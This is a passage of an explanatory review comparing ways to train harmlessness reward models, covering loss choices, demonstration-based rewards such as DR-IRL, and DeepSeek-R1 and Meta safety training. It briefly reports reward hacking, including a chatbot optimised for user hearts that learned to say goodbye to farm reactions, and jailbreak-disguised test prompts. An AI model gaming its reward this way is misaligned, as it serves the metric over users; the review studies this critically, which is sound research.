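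Unlike a Bradley-Terry reward, a classifier's score estimates the log-odds that a response beats a typical opponent. Suppose half the opponents have a true reward of 0 and half have 4. A response with a reward of 4 wins 74% of its comparisons and one with a reward of 2 wins 50%, so their log-odds are 1.05 and 0. The two responses keep their order, but the gap between them shrinks from 2 to 1.05, which matters for reinforcement learning but not for best-of-N sampling.

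### How the simulation worked

The responses came from Gemma 2B, Gemma 7B and Llama 3 8B, each before and after fine-tuning on demonstrations from GPT-4. Each of these six models generated ten responses to every training prompt in Anthropic's harmlessness and helpfulness datasets, which have about 42,000 prompts each. Sun and colleagues scored the responses with a golden reward model and treated its scores as ground truth.

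The simulated annotator imitated human error by choosing the better response with probability σ(β × difference in golden reward). This rule is exactly the Bradley-Terry model with all rewards multiplied by β, so if Bradley-Terry training does worse here, the cause cannot be that the annotator violated the model's assumptions. The annotator chose wrongly on 37% of the harmlessness pairs when β was 0.5 and on 5% when β was 10.

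The reward models were small and took as input only an embedding, a list of numbers that Gemma 2B produced to represent each prompt and response. Sun and colleagues trained one three-layer neural network with the Bradley-Terry loss and another as a classifier. They also trained a classifier with LightGBM, a program that combines many decision trees. Only the comparison between the two neural networks isolates the effect of the loss, because the LightGBM classifier is also a different kind of model.

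For each of about 2,300 test prompts per quality, the trained reward model picked one of 500 responses, and the golden reward model scored the pick. The experiments covered all 12,960 combinations of six language models, two datasets, three ways of choosing pairs, six noise levels, three reward models, four amounts of data and five random seeds. Using small reward models kept the total compute to about 6,000 processor-core hours. Developers normally fine-tune a whole language model as the reward model, and the losses might rank differently there.

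### Noise decides which loss does better

In the standard setting (40,000 annotations, β = 1), the classifiers generally gained more than the Bradley-Terry model on both harmlessness and helpfulness. Sun and colleagues report these results mainly in charts, which show the direction of the differences more clearly than their size.

| β | Wrong annotations, harmlessness | Wrong annotations, helpfulness | Better loss in general |
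|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 37% | 38% | Classifier |
| 0.7 | 33% | 34% | Classifier |
| 1 | 28% | 30% | Classifier |
| 3 | 14% | 14% | Bradley-Terry, or about equal |
| 5 | 9% | 9% | Bradley-Terry, or about equal |
| 10 | 5% | 5% | Bradley-Terry, or about equal |

The classifiers' performance fell less as the noise increased. Sun and colleagues report a clear advantage for Bradley-Terry at error rates below 10%. They tested no error rates between 14% and 28%, so the rate at which the classifiers overtake it is uncertain. When they varied the number of annotations from 5,000 to 40,000, the classifiers performed better throughout and improved more consistently with extra data. However, that comparison used β = 1, a noise level at which the classifiers were already ahead.

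Anthropic's harmlessness data would be as noisy as the data in the top row if the crowdworkers were wrong whenever the company's researchers disagreed with them. A developer with data this noisy has some reason to try a classifier. Careful screening of annotators, like that done for *Safe RLHF*, could lower the error rate enough for Bradley-Terry training to do at least as well.

Sun and colleagues argue after the fact that the classifier has an easier quantity to learn, because a response's chance of beating a typical opponent varies less than its chance of beating a particular one. That is true, but averaging over opponents also discards information. Suppose a response with a reward of 2 beats one with a reward of 0 and loses to one with a reward of 4. The annotator made no mistake, and a Bradley-Terry model is consistent with both results. The classifier, however, is trained on the same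 response once as a winner and once as a loser, which amounts to label noise. With accurate annotators, this would be most of the noise in the classifier's training data. With careless ones, it matters less, and the benefit of an easier target may outweigh the lost information. The experiment does not test either part of this explanation.

In the longer version of the paper, Sun and colleagues repeated the comparison on prompts from two other datasets, HelpSteer and UltraFeedback, and again found that classifiers generally did better. This is a useful check on the choice of prompts, but the same team ran it with the same method, and their golden reward model measures helpfulness rather than harmlessness. In the closest later work, Lee and colleagues fitted golden scores directly and found that no loss was always best.

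### Comparing responses to different prompts

The Bradley-Terry formula doesn't require both responses to answer the same prompt, so Sun and colleagues also drew pairs at random from the whole dataset. A reply about picking locks might be compared with one about medication. With 40,000 annotations and β at 1, these cross-prompt pairs produced better reward models than same-prompt pairs for both harmlessness and helpfulness.

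The proposed reason is that responses to different prompts tend to be further apart in reward, which makes the better one easier to identify. If the reward difference between two responses to the same prompt follows a bell curve with variance 1, an annotator with β at 1 answers correctly 67.5% of the time. If prompts differ in their average reward as much as responses to one prompt differ from each other, the variance for cross-prompt pairs is 2, and the annotator is right 72.5% of the time. (Sun and colleagues give these percentages for the variance of a single response's reward, but the percentages match the variance of the difference, which is twice as large.) The longer paper proves that cross-prompt pairs give at least as many correct answers on average as same-prompt pairs whenever the rewards for each prompt follow a symmetric curve with one peak, and the curves differ only in centre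 and width.

A further experiment supports this explanation. The golden reward model ranked ten responses to each prompt, and the team built one dataset from the two middle responses and another from the best and worst. With the two middle responses, same-prompt training often failed to produce a useful reward model, and cross-prompt pairs helped substantially. With the best and worst, cross-prompt pairs helped less but did no evident harm. Randomly chosen responses to one prompt were nearly as close in reward as the two middle ones, so ordinary preference datasets probably have this problem too. The problem may be worse for harmlessness, because a model that refuses most harmful requests will often produce two similar refusals.

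Choosing the best and worst responses to one prompt also widens the gap, but requires a reward model that can already identify them. Cross-prompt pairs don't need one, which makes them attractive at the start of a project.

However, annotators can give a higher share of correct answers without giving more useful ones. If replies about divorce nearly always beat replies about explosives, an annotator can be right every time and teach the reward model only which topics are safe. That information does not help best-of-N sampling, which chooses among replies to the same prompt. In these experiments, the annotators' answers evidently contained mostly useful information.

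Sun and colleagues also prove a result that supports the opposite choice of pairs. As comparisons accumulate, a Bradley-Terry network's reward differences approach the true ones, but the error bound includes the factor 1/(p(1 − p)), where p is roughly the probability that the better response wins. The factor is 4 when p is 0.5 and 101 when p is 0.99, so they conclude that annotators should compare responses with fairly similar rewards. Wide gaps help a reward model learn the order of responses, while narrow gaps help it learn the size of the differences. Grading by best-of-500 sampling depends only on the order, so it favours wide gaps.

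Human annotators may also find cross-prompt comparisons harder than the simulation implies, because they would have to weigh unrelated harms against each other. The golden scores may also be unreliable for comparing responses to different prompts. If the golden reward model learned from same-prompt pairs, its scores contain arbitrary terms that depend only on the prompt, so some of the score gaps between prompts don't reflect differences in harm.

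### What the simulated labels leave out

The golden reward model made all 40,000 annotations by comparing pairs of responses, and the 80,000 single-response labels come from those comparisons, so no response was judged on its own. The study therefore compares losses on the same annotations, and does not show whether single labels are cheaper to collect or more informative for training a reward model.

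Splitting pairs also avoids two of the main problems with real safety labels. Exactly half the examples are positive, so unsafe responses are never scarce. With same-prompt pairs, each comparison gives its prompt one positive and one negative example, so recognising dangerous prompts does not help the classifier predict the labels. A dataset of responses labelled safe or unsafe would have neither advantage. The golden reward model could have supplied such labels, for instance by labelling a response safe if its score, plus some noise, exceeded a threshold. Training on those labels and on comparisons of the same responses would have directly tested the two kinds of judgement.

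Simulated annotators also lack human inconsistency. Their mistakes are independent and depend only on the gap between two scores, so more data averages them out, but it does not reliably remove the errors of people who apply different thresholds, misjudge whole topics or change their minds. The golden reward model also evaluates the final result. If it rates a certain kind of harmful answer too highly, a reward model that learns the same mistake scores better in the evaluation.

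### People who gave both ratings and comparisons

For *HelpSteer2-Preference*, three to five people rated the two responses to each prompt and compared them by choosing one of six verdicts, from the first response being "much better" to the second being "much better." They could reject both responses as invalid but could not declare a tie.

Wang and colleagues found that the annotators' raw verdicts differed considerably, with a weighted Cohen's kappa of 0.489. This measure is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, and it counts large disagreements more heavily. They then kept the three most similar verdicts for each pair and dropped the 10% of pairs where even these differed widely, which raised kappa to 0.843. Dropping the 22% of pairs with no overall winner raised it to 0.878. Kappa for the helpfulness ratings was 0.791, but setting this against the filtered figures is unfair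 to the ratings, because the filtering had removed the most disputed pairwise comparisons.

The two kinds of judgement mostly agreed. The correlation between the strength of preference and the difference in helpfulness ratings was 0.90, and 93.4% of strong preferences came with a rating difference of three or four points. However, the same people had rated the responses just before comparing them, and may have chosen preferences to match their ratings. Separate groups of annotators would give a better measure of how far the methods agree.

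Regression on ratings beat plain Bradley-Terry training on these data, but Wang and colleagues closed most of the gap by multiplying each pair's loss by the strength of the preference. This version scored 92.7% on RewardBench overall and 93.2% on safety, slightly below regression on both. They conclude that the format of the data matters little as long as the loss uses all the information in it. In early experiments, however, they converted ratings into preferences by subtraction, and Bradley-Terry models trained on these preferences performed comparatively poorly. They suspect that people apply different expectations when they rate responses than when they compare them. If so, the winners and losers in Sun and colleagues' study may be poor stand-ins for labels that people give directly.

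The safety scores are weak evidence of how well reward models learn harmlessness from either format, because the team had excluded unsafe content from the dataset. Whatever the reward models learned about refusals must have come from general helpfulness data and from the earlier training of Llama 3.1 70B. That model already scored 82.8% on safety when used as a judge without any reward-model training.

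In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), experts judging aesthetic quality agreed more when they made comparisons than when they gave ratings. The correlation between an individual's ranking and the group's ranged from 0.78 to 0.92 with comparisons and from 0.71 to 0.87 with ratings. The experts also used the rating scale differently, with average scores ranging from 2.30 to 3.65 out of 5 and the share of scores at either extreme ranging from 10% to 81%. Comparisons reduced these differences between experts but didn't eliminate them, since some experts never declared a tie and one did so 25.7% of the time. Annotators who label safety probably differ in strictness too, although clear rules about what counts as harmful might reduce those differences.

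Ratings and comparisons can also conflict because people attend to different things in each task. In *Peering Through Preferences* (2023), annotators explained their ratings mainly by what was good about each response, and their rankings by how the responses differed. In one pair where the two judgements conflicted, they described the losing response as "a bit unnatural". Similarly, someone labelling refusals one at a time might check only for dangerous content and pass them all, but choose between two refusals by tone. A golden reward model uses the same score for both tasks, so a simulation built on it cannot reproduce this conflict.

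## Harmlessness experiments that replace pairs with approved responses

Sun, Shen and Ton kept the annotations fixed and changed the loss. Three other teams changed the data, training reward models on approved responses and comparing them with methods that learn from ranked pairs. All three reported that approved responses worked at least as well for harmlessness. In two of the experiments, however, the approved and ranked responses also came from different authors. Two of the papers contain results that are hard to explain.

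### GPT-4's answers against crowdworkers' rankings

Sun and van der Schaar ran an early, small test in 2024. They asked GPT-4 to answer the 42,500 training prompts in Anthropic's harmlessness data, but the service's content filter blocked about 40% of them, leaving 25,600 demonstrations. It blocked less than 3% of the helpfulness prompts. The filter presumably blocked the most blatantly harmful requests, so the demonstrations probably include too few of the cases where a harmlessness reward matters most.

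They fine-tuned GPT-2 on the demonstrations and trained their recommended reward model, Init-SFT, to distinguish the fine-tuned model's responses from the initial model's. They compared it with a Bradley-Terry model trained on the crowdworkers' original rankings. Each reward model selected the response it scored highest from many generated by the fine-tuned GPT-2, and GPT-4 judged the selected responses. They tested helpfulness the same way with a larger model, Gemma 2B.

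| Comparison | Harmlessness: win / tie / loss (%) | Helpfulness: win / tie / loss (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration-based reward against preference-based reward | 42 / 35 / 23 | 32 / 30 / 38 |
| Demonstration-based reward against no selection | 68 / 15 / 18 | 93 / 4 / 3 |
| Preference-based reward against no selection | 49 / 26 / 25 | 94 / 4 / 2 |

The margins of error are about two points, so the demonstration-based reward's lead on harmlessness is unlikely to be due to chance. It was slightly behind on helpfulness, possibly because good replies to harmful requests resemble one another, while good answers to ordinary questions vary a great deal. A few thousand examples may therefore be enough to show what a good refusal looks like, but too few to cover the range of good answers.

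The comparison favoured the demonstrations in two other ways. First, Init-SFT had trained on GPT-2's own responses, the kind it had to choose among in the test, while the preference-based model had trained on text from Anthropic's much larger models. Second, GPT-4 both wrote the demonstrations and judged the results, so a reward model that had learned to pick replies resembling GPT-4's could win without picking safer ones. When Sun and van der Schaar repeated the comparison with publicly available golden reward models as graders, the demonstration-based reward again matched or beat the preference-based one, so bias in GPT-4's judgments is less likely to explain the whole lead.

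Two further results in the same paper suggest that GPT-4's authorship mattered more than the format. Fine-tuning on GPT-4's demonstrations clearly improved the models, while fine-tuning on the responses that crowdworkers had chosen barely did. Both datasets consist of single approved responses and the training method was the same, so the format cannot explain the gap. DPO, which trains on pairs, also worked better with GPT-4's answers as winners and the initial model's responses as losers than with the crowdworkers' pairs.

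Sun and van der Schaar argue that demonstrations always have higher quality and less noise than preferences. This was probably true here, because GPT-4 wrote the demonstrations and was far stronger than the models whose responses the crowdworkers ranked. A company would have less reason to expect better data from demonstrations if tired contractors wrote them.

### Learning only from the winners

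Cai and colleagues trained AVA-d, their Bayesian method for learning from demonstrations, on only the chosen response in each of Anthropic's pairs. This avoided the problem of authorship, because the prompts and authors were the same as for the Bradley-Terry model, which trained on both responses. They measured how often each reward model scored the chosen response in a test pair above the rejected one, and repeated the test with two small base models, GPT-2 and BART.

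The pairwise method AVA-p adds two terms that use the rejected responses. One makes those responses less probable, and the other pushes the chosen response's final reward above the rejected one's. Preference Transformer, an older pairwise method, gives some parts of a response more weight than others.

| Method | Training uses rejected responses | GPT-2, harmlessness (%) | BART, harmlessness (%) |
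|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | Yes | 70.02 | 68.96 |
| Preference Transformer | Yes | 70.26 | 71.32 |
| AVA-p | Yes | 70.27 | 72.30 |
| AVA-p without the text-probability term | Yes | 70.54 | 70.36 |
| AVA-d | No | 70.54 | 70.36 |

AVA-d beat Bradley-Terry with both base models, but the last two rows are identical. Those rows also match on both helpfulness tests and one of the two summarization tests, for a total of five matches out of six. The November 2024 preprint and the version in the 2025 AAAI proceedings contain the same figures.

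Removing the term that compares rewards from the full AVA-p changed the accuracy on all six tests, so the term does affect training, and the match can't be explained by the two methods being the same. The results of the variant without this term also match those of a variant without the weights on individual tokens, again on five tests out of six and again with the only difference on summaries with BART. A mistake in compiling the table seems the most likely explanation. If the figures in the AVA-d row belong to the variant above it, the reward model that produced them was also trained on rejected responses.

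Even if the row is correct, the table supports at most the claim that a small reward model can learn to rank harmlessness pairs about as well from the winners alone as from the winners and losers together. Anthropic's harmlessness test set has about 2,300 pairs, so each accuracy has a standard error of about one point. AVA-d's half-point lead with GPT-2 is well within that. With BART, it led Bradley-Terry by 1.4 points but trailed the other two pairwise methods.

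The other columns hint at the pattern that Sun and van der Schaar found. Using rejected responses, as AVA-p does, changed accuracy on harmlessness by −0.3 points with GPT-2 and +1.9 with BART, and on helpfulness by +2.6 and +5.7. Approved responses alone may be closer to enough for harmlessness than for helpfulness, though this reading relies on the same doubtful row.

A crowdworker had to read both responses in a pair to choose the winner, so AVA-d needed as much human work as Bradley-Terry, even though it used only part of the outcome. The experiment therefore does not show that approved responses take less human work to collect.

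Cai and colleagues also did not use AVA-d's reward to make a language model more harmless. They tested best-of-N sampling and reinforcement learning with AVA-p, and they used AVA-d to train language models only on general instructions and mathematics. The results for AVA-p suggest that small differences in accuracy hardly matter in practice. Best-of-N sampling with AVA-p won 28.8% of harmlessness comparisons against sampling with Bradley-Terry and lost 28.6%.

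### Whether earlier work showed that demonstrations beat preferences

The largest harmlessness experiment of this kind is in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Dynamic Reward Scaling for LLM Alignment* (Cheng, Ma and colleagues, 2025), which appeared at ICLR in 2026. Cheng, Ma and colleagues start from the premise, which they credit to Li and colleagues, that learning a reward from demonstrations can outperform learning from preference data. But in their main experiments, Li and colleagues compare their methods with SFT and the self-play method SPIN, which both learn from demonstrations, and do not include a method trained on preferences.

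In their experiment with Anthropic's data, Li and colleagues first fine-tuned a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model on all 160,000 chosen responses. They then used an existing reward model, Beaver, to select the 10,000 highest-scoring responses. Training on these with a learned reward produced a model with a higher average score from Beaver than further fine-tuning on them did. This supports their claim that developers can get more out of demonstrations by learning a reward from them.

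Even that result is partly circular, because the same reward model, Beaver, selected the training examples and graded the outcome. Beaver was also trained on preference data. *Safe RLHF*, the same team's paper, uses a reward model to score helpfulness and a separate cost model to score harm. Li and colleagues describe Beaver as evaluating both, but if it is the helpfulness model, the higher scores may have little to do with harmlessness.

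Their other experiments used general conversations and tests of knowledge and reasoning. Their implicit method, IRFT, raised a 7-billion-parameter model's average score from 59.5% to 61.0%, the same as two rounds of SPIN.

Zeng and colleagues used the same two baselines, SFT and SPIN, so their results also don't show how demonstrations compare with preferences. In their summarisation experiment, a 1-billion-parameter model learned from summaries written by a 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model, which other researchers had trained with human preferences. Learning a reward from 10,000 of these summaries raised the smaller model's win rate against the larger one from 24% to 33%. The method required no new human comparisons, but the demonstrations depended on the human preferences used to train the larger model.

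Their experiment with general conversations is more relevant to harmlessness, but its result is discouraging. They tested the reward models on RewardBench, where guessing would score 50% on safety.

| Reward model | Safety (%) | Average of four categories (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model, fine-tuned on demonstrations | 62.2 | 55.9 |
| SPIN, first round | 61.7 | 43.8 |
| SPIN, second round | 52.0 | 38.9 |
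| Zeng and colleagues, first round | 50.2 | 68.5 |
| Zeng and colleagues, second round | 48.9 | 69.8 |

After two rounds, the reward model was much better at judging chat and reasoning but no better than chance at judging safety. SPIN's accuracy on safety also fell by about ten points, almost to chance, although SPIN has no separate reward model. Both methods treat demonstrations as good and the model's own responses as bad. If the demonstrations are mostly full, cooperative answers, this contrast may teach the reward model to favour cooperation even when the right response is a refusal. Approved responses can teach harmlessness only if they include harmless responses to harmful requests.

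### DR-IRL and its seven kinds of harm

Cheng and colleagues built their demonstrations around such requests. Their method, DR-IRL (dynamic rewards through inverse reinforcement learning), has three stages.

They first collected harmful instructions from two public datasets, Do-Not-Answer and Safety-Prompts. They took 1,000 in each of seven categories: insults, discrimination, crime, physical injury, damage to mental health, violations of privacy or property, and unethical conduct. They used equal numbers to keep common hazards from crowding out rare ones. The language model being trained then wrote the refusals. They prompted it to explain why it had refused the request in a series of notes of at most five words each, followed by a separator and a final answer.

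"Approved" is too strong a word for these responses. The team checked only some of them by hand, and the few examples in the paper include odd ones. When given the claim that rural children are less clever than urban ones, the model said it was refusing because of a language barrier and because the statement was off-topic. The prompt is also worded as if refusal were right whatever the instruction.

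Cheng and colleagues then trained a separate reward model for each category, using Li and colleagues' method of contrasting demonstrations with sampled responses.

The last stage trains the language model with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that compares several responses to the same prompt. GRPO computes each response's advantage by subtracting the group's average reward from the response's reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. If four responses score 3, 1, 1 and −1, the best one gets an advantage of 1.41, the worst −1.41 and the other two zero. Any reward term that depends only on the prompt cancels out, and so does the scale of the rewards. GRPO therefore avoids two weaknesses of rewards inferred from demonstrations, an unknown level and an unknown β.

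DR-IRL then multiplies the advantages by a difficulty weight with two factors. The first depends on how different the model's current response is from the demonstration. Another language model splits both texts into short statements, and a text encoder finds the closest match in the response for each statement in the demonstration. The difference δ is one minus the average similarity, and the factor is

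σ(δ) / σ(average δ in the category).

The second factor is the same for every prompt in a category. It is based on the average gap between the demonstrations' rewards and the sampled responses' rewards:

σ(average gap without outliers) / σ(average gap).

For example, a response with a δ of 0.6 in a category where the average is 0.3 gets a first factor of 1.12. If the average gap is 2.0 with outliers and 1.5 without them, the second factor is 0.93. The combined weight is 1.04, which raises the best response's advantage from 1.41 to 1.48. Larger changes are possible, but the first factor cannot exceed 1.46 if the similarities lie between 0 and 1. Cheng and colleagues are inconsistent about the purpose of the weights, saying in one passage that a larger first factor marks an easier example and in another that it marks a harder one.

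### What the DR-IRL results can support

The main test was StrongReject, a set of harmful requests. Cheng and colleagues disguised these with two jailbreak methods, which word a request so that it gets past a model's safety training. Scores run from 0 to 1, and higher is safer. STAIR, the strongest competing method, trains a model to reason about safety before it answers.

| Method | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen-2-7B |
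|---|---|---|
| No further training | 0.41 | 0.38 |
| GRPO with an ordinary reward | 0.81 | 0.52 |
| IRL: GRPO with rewards from demonstrations | 0.89 | 0.60 |
| STAIR | 0.88 | 0.85 |
| DR-IRL: IRL with difficulty weights | 0.94 | 0.88 |

Comparing GRPO with IRL comes closest here to comparing preferences with demonstrations, and IRL scored 0.08 higher with both language models. But the two methods also used different data. GRPO trained on a mixture of three preference datasets, one each for general helpfulness, safety and jailbreaks. The IRL rewards came from 7,000 refusals that the model itself wrote, spread evenly over seven kinds of harm. A pairwise reward model trained on the same 7,000 instructions might have improved just as much, because all of its data would have been about harm.

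Little of the gain comes from splitting the reward by category. DR-IRL scored 0.92 on Llama with a single reward model and 0.94 with seven, and the single-model version took about 100 GPU hours instead of 120.

The difficulty weights are more puzzling because they can change the size of each update only moderately, yet they raised Llama's score by 0.04 and Qwen's by 0.28. On Qwen, the rewards from demonstrations scored far below STAIR until Cheng and colleagues added the weights. The weights aren't specific to IRL, and when the team applied them to DPO, which learns from pairs, Llama's score rose from 0.51 to 0.58.

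Some of the published figures are also strange. The GRPO results for Llama and Qwen differ by exactly 0.50 percentage points on five of the eight benchmarks, which cover subjects as different as stereotypes, factual recall and mathematics. The IRL results on the mathematics benchmark are 87.13% for both models. Two different language models would almost never produce this pattern by chance, and the paper doesn't explain it. On XsTest, another safety benchmark, the refusal rate of the Llama version of DR-IRL is 99.00% in one table and 97.87% in another. Copying errors could explain all of this, but they would affect the rows on which the comparison between preferences and demonstrations depends, so those rows need to be checked against the original outputs before anyone relies on them.

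Cheng and colleagues also tested the reward models directly. For 1,000 prompts in each category, they paired the curated refusal with an ordinary reply from the language model and counted how often the reward model scored the refusal higher. Their reward models did so 91.1% of the time, while reward models from OpenAI and Anthropic averaged about 81% and 84%.

This test cannot show that the reward models recognise harm. The curated refusals had a distinctive form, with clipped notes before a separator, and the reward models had been trained on this same contrast between curated refusals and the model's replies. A reward model that had learned only to recognise the notes would pass. The models from OpenAI and Anthropic had no such clue. Many of the ordinary replies were probably refusals too, and in those pairs the "correct" answer was just to prefer the curated refusal. The reward models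 may also have seen the same pairs in training, since the training data also contained 1,000 prompts per category and Cheng and colleagues mention no separate set of curated refusals for this test.

A reward that detects only a response's source could still produce good scores on StrongReject. Every curated response was a refusal, so a language model that learns to imitate their style would learn to refuse without learning which requests it should refuse.

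One of the benchmarks may also share prompts with the training data. The stereotype test is part of Do-Not-Answer, which also supplied training instructions, and neither the paper nor its appendix mentions removing shared prompts. Any overlap probably had little effect on the results, since Llama already refused 87% of these prompts before any further training and 98% after DPO, compared with 99% after DR-IRL. StrongReject does not come from either source of training instructions, so this overlap cannot explain the main result.

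### How to run a fair test

A fair test would give each format the same prompts, authors, language model and number of annotation hours. None of these experiments matched all four. Cai and colleagues came closest by using the same prompts and authors, but their approved responses existed only because crowdworkers had compared pairs.

Annotation hours matter because the formats take different amounts of work. Suppose reading a response takes 30 seconds, deciding takes 10 seconds, writing a refusal takes three minutes, and half of all responses are acceptable. An annotator who has to approve one response per prompt would then read two on average to find an acceptable one.

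| Task | Time for each judgement | Judgements in 300 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Compare two responses | 70 seconds | 15,400 |
| Label one response safe or unsafe | 40 seconds | 27,000 |
| Read responses until one is acceptable | 80 seconds | 13,500 |
| Write a refusal | 180 seconds | 6,000 |

These times are guesses, and a real study would measure them, but they reveal a problem with collecting only approved responses. The annotator who approves 13,500 responses also rejects about 13,500 others. A method that learns only from approved responses would discard those rejections, while a classifier could use all 27,000 judgements as labels. Collecting approvals alone therefore makes most sense when good responses already exist, as in Sun and van der Schaar's example of conversations between customers and expert support staff.

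To separate the effect of who writes the responses from the effect of the feedback format, researchers could run the whole test twice. In one version, the language model being trained would write every response, and annotators would compare, label or approve them. In the other, staff would write some of the responses, which would be available in every format. The ranked pairs would include staff refusals paired with each other and with the model's best attempts, so authorship alone would not predict which response wins. The time staff spent writing would count towards the hours of every group that used their text.

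The experiments should also vary the loss separately from the data. Researchers could train one reward model on the ranked pairs with the Bradley-Terry loss and another as a classifier on the individual responses from those pairs, then do the same with approved responses and sampled negatives. All the reward models should start from the same base model, and each method should get the same number of tuning runs. Running each method with several random seeds would show how much the results vary by chance. Because a reward model can do well at best-of-N sampling and badly in reinforcement learning, the test should include both, with the same N and the same KL penalty for every method.

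New annotators should grade the results without knowing which reward model was used, on prompts that do not closely resemble any in the training data. Neither a language model that wrote demonstrations nor a reward model that selected them should be the judge. If one method's true win rate is 55%, excluding ties, about 800 untied comparisons would give an 80% chance of detecting its advantage.

Researchers should also test the reward models on harmful answers rewritten in the style of the demonstrations, paired with refusals rewritten in the style of the untrained model. For DR-IRL, they would put five-word notes and a separator in front of a harmful answer and compare it with a plain refusal. The reward model would still score the refusal higher if it had learned to detect harm, but would score the harmful answer higher if it had learned to detect the author's style.

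If approved responses outperformed ranked pairs only when staff had written the approved responses and the language model had generated all the responses in the pairs, the benefit would come from the staff's writing. A developer could then add staff-written refusals to the responses that annotators rank, and get the same benefit while still using comparisons.

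## What developers of deployed models use

Developers that describe their safety training have chosen different methods. DeepSeek trained a safety reward model on single responses labelled safe or unsafe, Meta trained one on ranked pairs, and Reflection AI has a language model grade each response by a fixed rule. All three approaches work well enough for a large, publicly available model. But none of the three companies reports training the same model with a different kind of safety data, so their choices don't show which kind is best. A company may also choose a format because it already has the data or guidelines for it.

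### DeepSeek's pairs and labels

*DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. The last stage of its training used separate reward models for helpfulness and safety.

For helpfulness, an earlier model, DeepSeek-V3, compared two responses to the same query. It judged each pair four times, with the responses in random order to average out any bias toward the first one. The team kept only pairs whose average scores differed by more than one point. They also kept the chosen and rejected responses similar in length overall, so that the reward model would not learn to prefer long answers, which left 66,000 pairs.

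The safety data consist of 106,000 prompts with model-written responses, labelled safe or unsafe according to written guidelines. The safety reward model has the same architecture and training settings as the helpfulness model but uses a pointwise loss. In a supplement to the paper, however, Guo and colleagues write that both reward models learned from ranked responses. The main text is probably right, since it gives the size of the labelled dataset and explicitly contrasts the two losses.

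The helpfulness model scores only the final answer, so that it interferes less with the reasoning. The safety model also scores the reasoning, because harmful material can appear there even if it is absent from the answer. Each training prompt belongs to either the helpfulness set or the safety set and gets only that set's reward. On a safety prompt, a flat refusal can therefore score as high as a thoughtful warning if both count as safe under the guidelines. DeepSeek does prefer the warning, though. In one of its evaluations, a safe answer gets five points, a refusal four and an unsafe answer none.

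R1's training used GRPO, as DR-IRL does. GRPO rewards each response relative to the others for the same prompt, which discards the fixed zero that labels provide. If half the responses to a prompt score 3.1 and half score 2.9, all are comfortably safe, but their advantages are +1 and −1, the same as if the scores had been 3 and −3. Small reward-model errors on safe responses can therefore influence training as much as a real violation does.

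The team used the reward models' scores only in the last 400 of 1,700 training steps, because training on them for longer encouraged reward hacking, in which a model earns high scores by exploiting a reward model's mistakes. In one run with the helpfulness model, the reward kept rising while the language model got worse at programming problems. The team gives no such example for the safety model, but that does not mean a pointwise reward is harder to exploit.

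### How safe R1 was

Guo and colleagues did not train a version of R1 without the safety reward, so the reward's effect is unknown. They tested the finished model with and without the external filter that DeepSeek uses in its own service. The filter first looks for risky keywords in the user's message. If it finds any, DeepSeek-V3 reads the message and the response and lists which of eleven written standards the response violates. The service can then retract the response.

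The main test had 1,120 questions in Chinese and English, and GPT-4o judged the answers. The team then repeated the test with jailbreak instructions added to the questions.

| System | Unsafe (%) | Refused (%) | Unsafe, with jailbreaks (%) | Refused, with jailbreaks (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 alone | 17.6 | 8.1 | 36.4 | 8.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1 alone | 25.2 | 5.6 | 85.9 | 1.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1 with filter | 8.5 | 27.3 | 4.3 | 87.3 |

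Without the filter, R1 gave more unsafe answers than V3, which started from the same base model. The pointwise reward may not be the cause, since R1 also had far more reasoning training. But the safety reward did not make R1 robust, and the filter provided most of the protection against jailbreaks.

Applying the safety reward to R1's reasoning did not make the reasoning safe either. On HarmBench, a public set of harmful requests, R1 without the filter scored 58.0% when the reasoning was hidden and 35.0% when it was included (higher is safer). The team attributes R1's low scores on this benchmark to copyright questions, such as requests for song lyrics, so the gap may be a poor guide to the reasoning's safety on more dangerous requests.

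### Meta's pairs and its users' hearts

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen et al., 2025) describes an almost opposite arrangement at Meta. The safety reward model learned from pairs of responses to adversarial prompts, which expert annotators had compared for safety violations. The helpfulness model also learned from pairs. A third reward was learned from single responses, labelled by whether users of the Meta AI chatbot had reacted to them with a heart.

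The team chose hearts partly because they correlated with continued use. Users whose share of hearts on the first day was ten percentage points higher had 8% higher odds of still being active in the second week, compared with 5% higher odds for thumbs-up.

The third reward model, P[Love], reads up to ten turns of conversation and predicts the probability that the latest response gets a heart. It is a classifier with the usual pointwise loss. Only about 0.1% of messages receive a heart, so the team raised the share to 10% in a training set of one million examples. This inflates the predictions without changing the ranking, so a predicted 50% corresponds to a true rate of about 0.9%. Every message without a heart counts as a negative example, although most users who don't react probably have no complaint.

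P[Love] was nevertheless good at predicting how users as a group would react. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, the average P[Love] score had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in hearts in live tests.

Han and colleagues then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. The model generated four responses to each prompt and learned from the one with the highest reward. The weight on helpfulness was 0.7 and the weight on safety was 0.3 in every version, while the weight on hearts varied. Each version answered at least a million prompts from real users. The figures for violations and false refusals come from separate offline tests.

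| Weight on hearts | Change in heart rate | Messages containing "bye" (%) | Safety violations (%) | False refusals (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0.72 | 11.4 | 14.9 |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | 2.0 | 12.8 | 13.8 |
| 0.3 | +28% | 2.8 | 12.7 | 14.6 |

A 28% increase means about 28 extra hearts per 100,000 messages. The smaller increase is much less certain, with a 95% confidence interval from under 1% to 19%.

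The model had partly learned to get hearts by ending conversations. People often leave a heart as they say goodbye, and in the training data a message containing "bye" was twice as likely as average to get one. The version with the highest weight on hearts repeatedly said goodbye to a user who was typing gibberish. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. The average helpfulness reward fell from 1.53 for the baseline to 1.46 for one version and 1.28 for the other.

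Rewarding hearts also worked against safety, because users seldom react warmly to a refusal and P[Love] sometimes gave appropriate refusals low scores. Removing such examples with a safety classifier barely helped, and the team relied on the safety reward to counteract the bias. Violations still rose by more than a percentage point. The rise was no larger at the higher weight, and the paper gives no margin of error, so it could be due to chance. But the bias is still a reason not to use users' approval of single responses in place of safety labels.

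### Grading one response by a written rule

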